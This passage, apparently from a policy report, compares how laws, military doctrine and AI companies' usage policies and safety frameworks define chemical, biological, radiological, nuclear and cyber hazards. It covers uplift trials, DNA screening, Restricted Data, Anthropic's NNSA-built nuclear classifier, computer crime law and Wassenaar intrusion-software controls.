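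Parts of Anthropic's clause treat the hazards differently. A separate line forbids modifying biological or chemical agents to change properties such as their lethality, ability to spread or resistance to medical treatment. For nuclear weapons, the examples of critical technology are producing and enriching fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion) and designing the device. Anthropic seems to have asked, as one does in threat modeling, what would help a weapon maker most in each case.

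Live vaccines are a hard case for the clause on biological agents. Their developers weaken a virus so that it provokes immunity without causing serious disease. This means adjusting its virulence, which the clause forbids without distinguishing increases from decreases. Such a developer would have to either rely on Anthropic to interpret the clause sensibly or apply to the company's life sciences verification program.

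AI hazard taxonomies also adopted the CBRN grouping. When MLCommons published the first version of its safety benchmark in 2024, it used CBRNE to explain its "indiscriminate weapons" category and kept the military term "high yield" to describe the explosives. In the law of war, "indiscriminate" describes attacks that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. That may be why the later version of the list covers cluster munitions, which are conventional weapons but notorious for killing civilians years after a war.

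### Four test cases

The differences are easiest to see with weapons near the edges of the definitions.

| Case | UN, 1948 | US criminal law, section 2332a | US military doctrine | OpenAI and Anthropic usage policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure-cooker bomb | No | Yes | No | Banned |
| Dirty bomb | Yes | Yes | Right type, but perhaps too small | Banned |
| Tear gas | No, in normal use | Only if someone designs or intends it to kill or seriously injure | Very unlikely | Unclear |
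| Cyberattack that kills thousands | Possibly, as a future weapon | Mostly no | No | Banned under separate rules on hacking |

In April 2013 two brothers set off two pressure-cooker bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring hundreds. Fandom's wiki article *Weapons of mass destruction* notes that the FBI's criminal complaint called the device a "weapon of mass destruction". In 2015 a jury convicted the surviving brother, Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, on 30 counts, several of them for using or conspiring to use such weapons. He received a death sentence, which an appeals court overturned and the Supreme Court restored in 2022.

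Many people found it strange to call a pressure-cooker bomb a weapon of mass destruction. The United States had invaded Iraq a decade earlier over weapons of mass destruction, and the term did not then refer to homemade bombs. But section 2332a covers any destructive device, and the bomb was an ordinary example of one, so the jury did not have to decide how much destruction counts as "mass".

All three definitions recognize radiological weapons as a type. Section 2332h of the U.S. Code also makes it a crime to knowingly make or possess one, even if no one uses it. But radiological weapons may not meet the military's requirement of scale. In 1987, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine and passed the glowing material around. Four people died, about 250 were contaminated, and authorities screened more than 100,000. A deliberate attack could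 be worse than this accident, but the accident suggests that an attack would cause relatively few deaths, a great deal of fear and a very expensive cleanup. The Air Force manual also discusses devices meant to irradiate a single person, which could hardly cause mass casualties.

The legal status of tear gas can depend on who uses it and why. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans riot-control agents as a method of warfare but allows them for law enforcement, so police may legally use tear gas but soldiers in battle may not. The UN formula covers only "lethal" chemical weapons. Section 2332a would not normally treat tear gas as a toxic-chemical weapon, but it might apply to someone who released it in a sealed room, intending to suffocate the people inside.

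AI usage policies don't settle whether riot control agents count as chemical weapons. Anthropic bans "chemical weapons" without saying whether it uses the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition. A manufacturer that wanted help designing a safer riot control canister for the police could argue that it was not designing a weapon at all. That argument is weaker under OpenAI's broader ban on weapons development, which includes conventional weapons, but OpenAI's policy doesn't mention riot control either.

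A cyberattack could do far more damage than a pressure-cooker bomb, but it falls mostly outside the definitions. If hackers crashed passenger trains across a country, the military definition would not apply, because the attack would not be chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. Section 2332a might apply if they made a factory release poison gas, but not if they killed the same number of people by derailing trains. The UN formula could cover a cyberattack if a court or a diplomat were willing to call software a weapon with effects comparable to those of the atomic bomb.

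AI companies deal with this by treating cyberattacks as a separate danger, and events have supported that choice. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that it had. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at its highest danger level in any category, and it reached that level for cyber capabilities, which military doctrine does not class as WMD.

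### How the four hazards differ

A successful attack using any of the CBRN hazards could be terrible, but the obstacles a malicious person would face differ much more from one hazard to another. How much an AI model would help depends on those obstacles.

The Air Force manual describes the technology behind nuclear weapons as well known and says the greatest challenge is getting enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium, neither of which occurs naturally in sufficient quantities. Producing them takes industrial plants that are expensive and hard to hide. Good advice from a chatbot would not give a small group such a plant, but it could matter more to a government that already had one.

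Radiological material is easier to find than the material for a nuclear weapon, since hospitals and industry use it. Building a crude radiological device also takes less skill, so a builder has less to learn from a model. The damage from such a device is likely to be smaller than from a nuclear weapon.

Chemical weapons can be made with ordinary industrial equipment, which makes their production hard to detect. But an attacker may need large quantities to cause mass casualties, and has to make and spread the chemical without being caught or poisoned first. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and a great deal of money when it released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but it was far less deadly than the cult had hoped.

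Biological agents are different because some can spread from person to person, so an attacker would not need to make enough to infect everyone. The equipment and many of the techniques are also common in universities, hospitals and drug companies, so skill and knowledge are a larger share of what an attacker lacks. Aum tried biological weapons before it turned to sarin. Its attempt to spread anthrax in 1993 made nobody seriously ill, partly because it used a harmless vaccine strain.

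A model's advice could therefore make the most difference in biology, where the possible harm is also among the greatest. But some laboratory skill comes only from practice, and people disagree about how much of it an AI tutor can convey.

### OpenAI's decision to split the grouping

OpenAI used to track CBRN as one category, but its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) split it in two. Biological and chemical capabilities became a "tracked category", with tests and capability thresholds, while nuclear and radiological capabilities became a "research category", which has no thresholds.

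OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm, and a way to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be a harm that people could not already cause with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

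OpenAI did not go through these criteria one by one for nuclear weapons, but its reasons mainly concern two of them, plausibility and measurability. Physical barriers, such as the need for fissile material and specialized equipment, make it less plausible that a model's help would be enough. The danger is also hard to measure because much of the necessary expertise is classified, and OpenAI said this prevents it from being fully studied outside a classified setting.

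The second reason is somewhat suspect, because a danger is no smaller when a company cannot test for it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the accompanying announcement, describes tracked categories as areas with mature evaluations, so the split partly reflects which tests exist. To its credit, OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons, checks how well they do so, and has said it would work with the US government on assessing the risk.

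The reasons fit radiological weapons poorly. A dirty bomb needs no fissile material, and its ingredients are not state secrets. OpenAI's only separate point about radiological weapons is that nuclear risks are probably much more severe, so it would study those first. The framework could have argued that a dirty bomb would rarely kill thousands of people, which is likely true, but it doesn't.

Chemical weapons stayed in the tracked category but did not get equal treatment either. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses their results as the indicator for the whole category. The "Critical" threshold is almost entirely about biology. A model that is excellent at chemistry but mediocre at virology might therefore score lower than it should. This seems unlikely with general-purpose models, which tend to improve at both together,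 but specialized scientific models could be more uneven.

Later documents have kept the split in substance. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 lists CBRN as a single risk again, but the two upper tiers of the accompanying table mention only biological and chemical threats. The text also repeats the 2025 reasoning about classified information almost word for word. An AI that could greatly speed up a nuclear weapons program would not clearly belong in any tier.

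*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was again revising its Preparedness Framework, after Astra neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On September 1, OpenAI was still judging Astra by the existing framework's thresholds.

### Evidence from uplift trials

The case for tracking biology separately would be stronger if experiments showed that AI models help people with it. Several companies and research groups have run such experiments, and the results depend heavily on whether participants were given written or practical tasks.

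In January 2024, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, one of the earliest studies of whether a language model helps people create biological threats. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 in addition to the internet. The participants answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts graded the answers out of ten. Average accuracy was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, so both could be due to chance.

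Newer models produced larger differences in written exercises. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The margins of error were wide, about 13 points either way. Anthropic decided that it could not rule out a dangerous level of help and released the model with stronger safeguards.

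*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found an even larger effect on computer-based problems. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than with novices using them, which suggests that the novices' involvement lowered accuracy.

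AI assistance has shown less benefit in laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet while attempting ordinary virology tasks in a laboratory. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, or about four people compared with five. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but neither these differences nor the difference in completion rates was statistically significant.

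Hardly anyone in either group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect and doesn't prove that AI gives no practical help. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances.

All of these trials used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable. The participants also differed from the people in most threat models. A determined group with money could practice for years, hire a technician and try again after failing. The written tests probably overstate what such a group would gain, because a group with a good plan may still be unable to build a weapon. An eight-week trial with beginners may understate the gain.

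The trials also cover only biology. They provide some support for treating biology as the hazard where AI help matters most, but almost none for any particular treatment of chemistry, which OpenAI's framework places in the same category. There are no comparable public trials for the nuclear and radiological parts of CBRN.

### The case for keeping the four together

Companies can still reasonably use the grouping in usage policies, which serve a different purpose from capability thresholds. A company can forbid people from building nuclear weapons without knowing how much its model would help them. Customers can understand the rule without reading a threat assessment, and few honest ones will object to it.

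Attackers can also switch weapons, as Aum Shinrikyo did when its biological weapons failed and it turned to chemical ones. A company that monitored only for biological weapons would have missed the attack that worked. The Air Force manual adds that an enemy may combine the agents. A single team that covers all four CBRN categories is more likely than separate teams to notice a user who asks about anthrax in March and nerve gas in May.

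There is also a legal reason for the grouping. California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice both name chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together, so a company that dropped two of them would still have to address them somewhere. OpenAI's governance framework shows that a company can address all four without claiming to measure them equally well.

The grouping causes more trouble when a company is equally strict about all four categories. Few people have a legitimate need for details of warhead design, but millions of students, doctors, farmers and factory workers have ordinary questions about germs and poisons, and hospital physicists need to know how to handle a radiation source. A filter that blocked every detailed question about CBRN materials would hinder these people far more than it would hinder weapons designers.

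## Controlled agents, classified information and the limits of lists

A filter that lets students and farmers ask ordinary questions needs a way to identify dangerous requests. Governments have long had the same problem with physical materials, and they use two kinds of rule. A list names the items that people may not hold or trade without permission. A purpose test covers any item, listed or not, if someone intends to use it for a prohibited purpose.

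### Lists of agents and chemicals

The United States keeps a list of "select agents", several dozen bacteria, viruses, fungi and toxins that the government considers severe threats to people, animals or crops. A laboratory that wants to work with one must register, keep an inventory and send its staff for FBI background checks. People who break the rules can go to prison for up to ten years.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few uses other than as weapons, such as sarin. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. A chemical's schedule determines what a country must declare and which sites inspectors may visit. The Australia Group, an informal club of more than 40 governments, keeps common lists of chemicals, pathogens and equipment that its members agree to control through export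 licenses. It first met in 1985, after Iraq had bought ingredients for chemical weapons from ordinary suppliers abroad.

Lists are easy to apply. A customs officer can check a shipping label against a schedule of controlled chemicals without understanding the chemistry. An AI company could give a classifier the names on the select agent list, write test questions about each one, and measure how many the classifier flags.

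But officials chose those names for the select agent rules, which control vials and cultures, mainly by recording each transfer between registered laboratories. The US National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) points out that "select agent" is a regulatory label rather than a biological term. When deciding what to list, officials also weigh economic damage, public perception, intelligence reports, available treatments and how common the agent is in nature.

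The list is therefore a poor guide to which pathogens could cause the next pandemic. Several select agents infect only plants. SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, is on the list only in artificial hybrids with the original SARS virus. Presumably officials saw little point in restricting access to a virus that was already widespread.

A filter that matched names would also block many harmless questions. Botulinum toxin is on the list, and it is the active ingredient in Botox. A rancher might ask when to vaccinate cattle against anthrax. The regulations handle such cases through exclusions, such as the one for the anthrax strain in the livestock vaccine, but a company that copied only the names would leave them out.

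### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a chemical weapon covers every toxic chemical and its precursors "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty, as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion, and it applies whether or not a chemical appears in the treaty's schedules. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar test, based on whether the types and quantities of an agent have a peaceful justification.

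Chlorine is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules because water companies and factories use it so widely. It was still a chemical weapon under the treaty's purpose test when Syrian government forces dropped it on towns during the civil war. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned a former Russian spy with a nerve agent that was also missing from the schedules. The same test already prohibited the attack, and the treaty's members added that family of chemicals to Schedule 1 the following year.

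The same test would be harder for an AI company to apply. Its model could help with any chemical unless the user meant to hurt someone, but it would usually have only what the user types as evidence of intent, whereas an inspector can visit a factory and compare its stocks with its order book. A poisoner can claim to be a toxicologist, and a real toxicologist may not think to explain why she is asking.

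The part of the test about types and quantities is more useful, because it can reveal a mismatch between what people say and what they ask for. If someone claims to be calibrating a gas detector but wants enough of the gas to fill a drum, the request shows that the claim is false. This comparison is often unavailable, however, because most questions don't mention an amount.

The purpose test suits a usage policy better than a classifier. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid weapons development regardless of the material used, and they can investigate an account before closing it. A classifier has to decide within seconds, often from a single message, so its designers are more likely to rely on the names of materials.

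### From lists to functions in DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order have struggled with this choice for more than 20 years. A customer sends a sequence of letters, and the company makes the molecule. Many suppliers first compare the order with sequences from dangerous organisms and look into the customer if they find a match.

Even a list of one agent has to define what counts as that agent. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesize the smallpox virus without permission, and defined the virus to include derivatives with more than 85% of its gene sequence. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that this definition arguably covered the related virus in the smallpox vaccine. DNA suppliers worried that they could commit a serious felony by filling an order for vaccine research. In 2006 a federal advisory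 board recommended repealing the provision. In 2008 the Justice Department concluded that the provision did not generally cover other natural poxviruses, but Congress did not change the wording.

The same advisory board asked whether the government could replace its list of organisms with a rule based on what a sequence does. Such a rule would cover a dangerous new organism before anyone had named it. The National Research Council's committee studied the question and found that it involved two tasks, only one of which was feasible.

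The feasible task was classification, or deciding whether a new sequence belongs with a known group. The committee proposed two measurements. "Content" is how many of an agent's parts must be present for the sequence to count as the whole agent. "Distance" is how much each part can differ from the original and still count. A supplier could apply these measurements without knowing whether the resulting organism would work.

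The committee thought it might be decades, or more than a century, before anyone could reliably predict from a genetic sequence whether an organism would be dangerous. Whether a microbe causes disease depends on its host and surroundings as well as its genes, and one species can have both harmful and harmless strains. The committee also warned that anyone who could make such predictions would be much closer to designing a dangerous organism.

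That warning applies to AI filters too. A classifier that only recognizes names needs little expertise, but one that could assess an unfamiliar organism would contain knowledge worth stealing. The committee preferred to keep the list, with one system to define more clearly what it covers and a voluntary "yellow flag" system for sequences of concern outside it. It had not studied the costs, so it did not recommend that the government build either system.

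Some of the committee's pessimism now looks dated. In 2025 researchers used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked. But recognizing harmful functions is still difficult. *ADAPT*, a 2026 proposal for a new detection program, notes that existing labels cover only a fraction of known disease-causing functions. The software that predicts what proteins do also performs much worse on rare functions, including many harmful ones.

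US screening guidance has moved toward judging sequences by their function. The first guidance, in 2010, focused on regulated agents. *Annotation of Functions of Sequences of Concern* describes the 2023 revision as a shift toward any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever organism it comes from. A 2024 framework began with the regulated agents, and Rutgers told its researchers that the framework was due to adopt the wider definition on October 13, 2026. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

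Suppliers had trouble with the wider definition before it took effect. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* calls the official definitions unclear and says they often leave the supplier to decide what counts. A strict supplier can lose customers to a lax one. In a comparison of screening tools, *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, one tool flagged part of a virus that infects only bacteria, because a short stretch of it resembled a controlled human virus. List-based rules flag too little instead, and CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* expects them to miss more AI-generated agents over time.

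The White House issued a replacement policy on November 5, 2026. It requires the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to maintain a list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. NIST will also test the screening software, so suppliers' own assurances will no longer be enough. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters, verify customers and report flagged orders. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

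When an order matches, the supplier checks the customer to find out who wants the DNA and why. This two-step process is sensible because neither a list nor a function rule can distinguish a vaccine developer from someone who places the same order intending harm. Anthropic's verification program for life scientists does something similar for people whose work triggers its filters.

The screening rules don't cover privately funded laboratories, which can keep buying from suppliers that don't screen, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Screening would provide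 a second chance to stop someone whom their companies' own filters had missed.

A separate policy, released in July 2026, moves further from lists by barring federal support for certain research on biological agents based on its possible results. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that it replaced rules built around a limited list of pathogens. The new test is whether work could have "significant negative societal consequences" and risks one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment. Anthropic's ban on modifying biological agents includes some of the same properties.

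A test like this covers organisms it doesn't name, but it is much harder to apply than a list. The policy prohibits federal support for work that "could result in" the harmful consequences, and requires review of work that "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes. Two careful scientists could easily disagree about which phrase described their experiment. They could ask a review board, but a classifier would have to assign a category without one.

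### Restricted Data

Everything so far concerns dangerous materials, or instructions for making them. In nuclear weapons, US law also controls the information itself.

The Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category, including most of what a student of reactor engineering needs.

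Restricted Data is called "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whereas most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. The government interprets this to mean that a physicist working privately at home could create Restricted Data even if she had never seen a classified document.

This makes it very hard for a company working alone to write a proper test of an AI model's knowledge of nuclear weapons design. To find out whether its model can solve the problems that would delay a weapons designer, the company needs questions about those problems and an answer key. The answers to the hardest questions would be Restricted Data, which the company's staff may not see without a clearance and a reason to see it.

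They couldn't safely work out the answers themselves either. If they got one right, they might have created Restricted Data, and passing it to a colleague could be a crime if they had reason to believe it would harm the United States or help a foreign country. They also couldn't check it, because officials generally refuse to confirm or deny such guesses. Even a list of well-chosen questions could show a reader which problems mattered. A company can lawfully write a test from declassified textbooks, but it would cover the part of the subject that worries the government least.

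Because of these limits, OpenAI said it could not fully study nuclear risk outside a classified setting. Anthropic took the problem to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons.

### The NNSA and Anthropic's nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department, maintains the nuclear stockpile and works to stop other countries and terrorists from acquiring nuclear weapons. It began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Its experts "red teamed" the model, meaning they tried to make it misbehave to find its weaknesses. They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in one. The program later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

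The testing addressed half of the problem, since people with clearances could ask the questions and judge the answers. Anthropic still needed to detect dangerous conversations on its own service, but its staff had no clearances and the NNSA had no right to read users' chats.

After about a year of red teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a set of risk indicators, which were signs that a conversation was about developing weapons and not about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote them in a form it could share with the company's staff, and Anthropic then turned them into a classifier.

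To test the classifier, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. The company then made changes and repeated the process. Using synthetic prompts let the NNSA keep its secrets and Anthropic keep users' conversations within the company.

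Anthropic announced the results on August 21, 2025. The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

The figure for harmless prompts is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. Every error was a missed weapons prompt, so the percentages are consistent only if nearly three quarters of the test prompts were about weapons. In a set of a little over 300, that leaves roughly 80 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 50 would have about a one-in-five chance of making no mistakes on 80. On a service where almost everyone who mentions nuclear physics is a student, an engineer or a worried newspaper reader, that error rate could produce many false alarms.

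The classifier produced some false positives when Anthropic deployed it experimentally on a percentage of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news, presumably because its indicators were based on what weapons questions look like in quieter periods. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify these as harmless.

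The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because the red teamers weren't working from the NNSA's examples, though they were still only simulating misuse. Anthropic said the classifier performed well on real traffic but gave no detection rate, which would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many real attempts there were.

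Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. When Anthropic later announced work with the Energy Department on scientific research, it listed the classifier among their past projects.

The NNSA's indicators are a list of warning signs rather than materials. They are meant to help infer purpose from the content of a conversation, which suits a chatbot better than a schedule of substances would. Unlike the chemicals on Schedule 1, however, the indicators are secret, so a physics teacher whose lesson plan sets off the nuclear classifier cannot look up why.

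### Published information

Export law takes nearly the opposite approach to information that is already public. The Commerce Department's export rules generally do not apply to unclassified technology published without restrictions, such as in a journal or library book. An American engineer can email a published paper on a pump to a colleague abroad without a license, even if she would need one to send her employer's unpublished drawings of the same pump. ITAR, the State Department's rules for military goods, similarly excludes technical data in the public domain.

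Restricted Data has no automatic exclusion of this kind. If a newspaper prints a nuclear secret, the government can still treat the information as secret, and officials will usually decline to say whether the report is accurate.

An AI company could easily defend the export rule to users, because refusing to repeat what is in every university library seems pointless. California's law on frontier AI has a similar exemption. Under the rule, the company also would not have to judge a user's purpose. But the rule assumes that combining facts does not make them more harmful.

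In the 1960s the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested that assumption. It asked a few young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources. After about three years they had a design that the laboratory's experts considered credible. Most of their work was finding the right public facts, discarding the wrong ones and calculating what followed.

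The government made a similar point in court in 1979, when it tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, said he had used only unclassified sources and interviews. The government replied that the article could still contain Restricted Data, because nobody had put those ideas together in public before. A judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. No higher court ruled on whether the government could treat information as secret when a private citizen had worked it out.

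A model can do this kind of collecting for anyone who asks. It can choose among sources that disagree, put the steps in order, translate a useful paper and explain why an attempt failed. The written biology trials roughly indicate the value of this help, because participants without AI still had the internet, and therefore most of the published literature. The advantage that newer models gave probably came mostly from finding, explaining and applying public information.

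ITAR treats help as a service, separate from the information it conveys. An American who trains a foreign army to maintain its missiles may need government approval even if everything he teaches comes from public sources. An AI company that borrowed only ITAR's exclusion for published information would miss this distinction, because a user who asks a model to plan a project and fix each mistake is using it more like a trainer than a library.

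## Cyber capability and unauthorized access

Hardly anyone has a good reason to make nerve gas, but companies hire thousands of people to break into their computers and find weaknesses before criminals do. These testers use much the same methods as criminals, and computer crime law separates the two groups mainly by whether they had permission.

### Authorization in computer crime law

The main American statute on unauthorized access is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The Act, codified at *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet.

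Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whether access is a crime depends largely on authorization rather than technique. Someone who reads a colleague's password off a sticky note and logs in to her email can commit the same offense as someone who spends a month finding an unknown flaw in the mail server. A consultant the company hired to test both methods commits no offense. The penalty depends largely on motive and result. A first offense of obtaining information usually carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if the offender did it for financial gain. Someone who deliberately damages a computer and knowingly or recklessly kills someone by doing so can be sentenced to life in prison.

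The Act never defines "without authorization", and courts disagreed for years about people who had permission to use a computer but used it for a bad reason. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* describes *Van Buren v. United States*, which settled much of this disagreement. A Georgia police officer had run a license plate search on his department's system for money. He had access to the database, but only for police work.

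In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the officer. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, the Court held that people exceed their authorized access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. The officer was allowed to use this database, so his corrupt motive did not make the search a federal hacking crime. Mann, in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*, called the opinion a firm rejection of the Justice Department's reading.

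The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but it left open what counts as a gate. A password clearly counts, but it is unclear whether a ban on automated scanning in a website's terms of service does.

In May 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors that breaking a website's terms of service was not enough to justify charges. It also told them, for the first time, not to charge people for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of device or service safer. Someone who finds a flaw and then demands money from the owner does not qualify.

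The 2022 policy matters most to researchers who never asked for permission. For example, a student might notice that her hospital's website exposes other patients' records and check a few to be sure before reporting it. She may well have accessed those records without authorization, but federal prosecutors should now decline to charge her. The policy did not change the Act, however, and the legal publisher JD Supra points out that it has no effect on civil liability, so the hospital could still sue her.

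Other countries' laws also depend on permission. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention, requires its members to outlaw access to a computer "without right". It applies the same condition to intercepting data, damaging data and seriously hindering a system.

The Budapest Convention also requires members to outlaw making or sharing a program designed or adapted primarily for one of these offenses, but only if the person intends it to be used that way. The treaty expressly excludes tools for "the authorised testing or protection of a computer system".

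### Offensive cyber operations

Armed forces also break into computers without the owners' permission. American military doctrine defines offensive cyberspace operations as missions to project power in and through cyberspace. It classifies a mission as offensive or defensive by the purpose of the authority that ordered it, regardless of the techniques the operators use.

In 2016, US Cyber Command broke into accounts that the Islamic State used to run its media operation, locked out the administrators and deleted files. A criminal who did the same to a newspaper could be sentenced to years in prison.

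The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts "lawfully authorized" investigative, protective and intelligence activity by American police and intelligence agencies. The exemption doesn't mention the armed forces, which rely on other laws, including one that lets the secretary of defense conduct cyber operations with the proper approval. But one government's approval doesn't prevent another from prosecuting the people involved. In 2018 American prosecutors charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers over the hacking of the Democratic Party, although the officers were presumably following orders.

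"Authorization" can therefore mean an owner's permission or a state's permission to act against the owner's wishes. AI companies that borrow military language usually omit the second meaning. METR's comparison of frontier safety frameworks lists a category called "Offensive Cyber Operations" in Amazon's framework and "Offensive Cyberoperations" in Microsoft's. Both companies apply the term to attacks their models might enable, with no exception for attacks that a government has lawfully ordered.

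### The Wassenaar definition of intrusion software

In 2013, export-control officials tried a different approach, defining dangerous software by what it does. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries (41 at the time) that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. Each country applies the lists through its own law. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, traces the new control on "intrusion software" to the Arab Spring, when it emerged that Western companies had sold surveillance technology to repressive governments. Britain and France negotiated its addition to the list.

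To meet the definition, software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It also had to extract or change data, or modify a program's "standard execution path" so that the program would run instructions from outside.

The members controlled the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. The campaign group Privacy International defended this design in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, arguing that the controls were aimed at the software that creates, delivers and instructs malware, not at the malware on a victim's device. Researchers could presumably still exchange malware samples.

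Security researchers Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, supported the aim of protecting dissidents but still thought the definition covered basic techniques of their trade, which they compared to a carpenter's saws and hammers. Microsoft's Detours library, for example, intercepts a running program and changes what it does next. Engineers use it to monitor software and fix security flaws without waiting for a new version. An early personal firewall for Windows also installed itself by altering the operating system's execution path.

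They thought the two-step design made this worse because it controlled automation. Researchers had begun to build programs that generate exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) to learn which flaws were most urgent to fix. They could legally share a single exploit but might need a license to share the program that produced it. The definition exempted debuggers and a few other types of tools, but defenders used many more.

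A year later, Bratus (2015) raised a more fundamental objection in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*. The drafters wanted a technical test that would spare officials from judging anyone's intent, but their definition replaced the attacker's intent with the programmer's, because a program's "standard" execution path is whatever its programmers meant it to do. Nobody can reliably work that out from the code. If they could, finding security flaws would be easy.

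Supporters of the wording could reply that an ordinary update doesn't evade detection or defeat protections, so it would fall outside the definition. Bratus answered that security defenders often have to defeat protections too. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, uses protections to shield itself from the people trying to remove it.

The May 2015 American proposal to apply the control went further than the Wassenaar text. According to Hinck, the Commerce Department said that commercially available products for penetration testing (simulated attacks ordered by a system's owner) would need export licenses. Any exploit that a researcher sent abroad or showed to a foreign national might also need one. An American who found a flaw in a German company's software might have needed a license to show the company how an attack would work.

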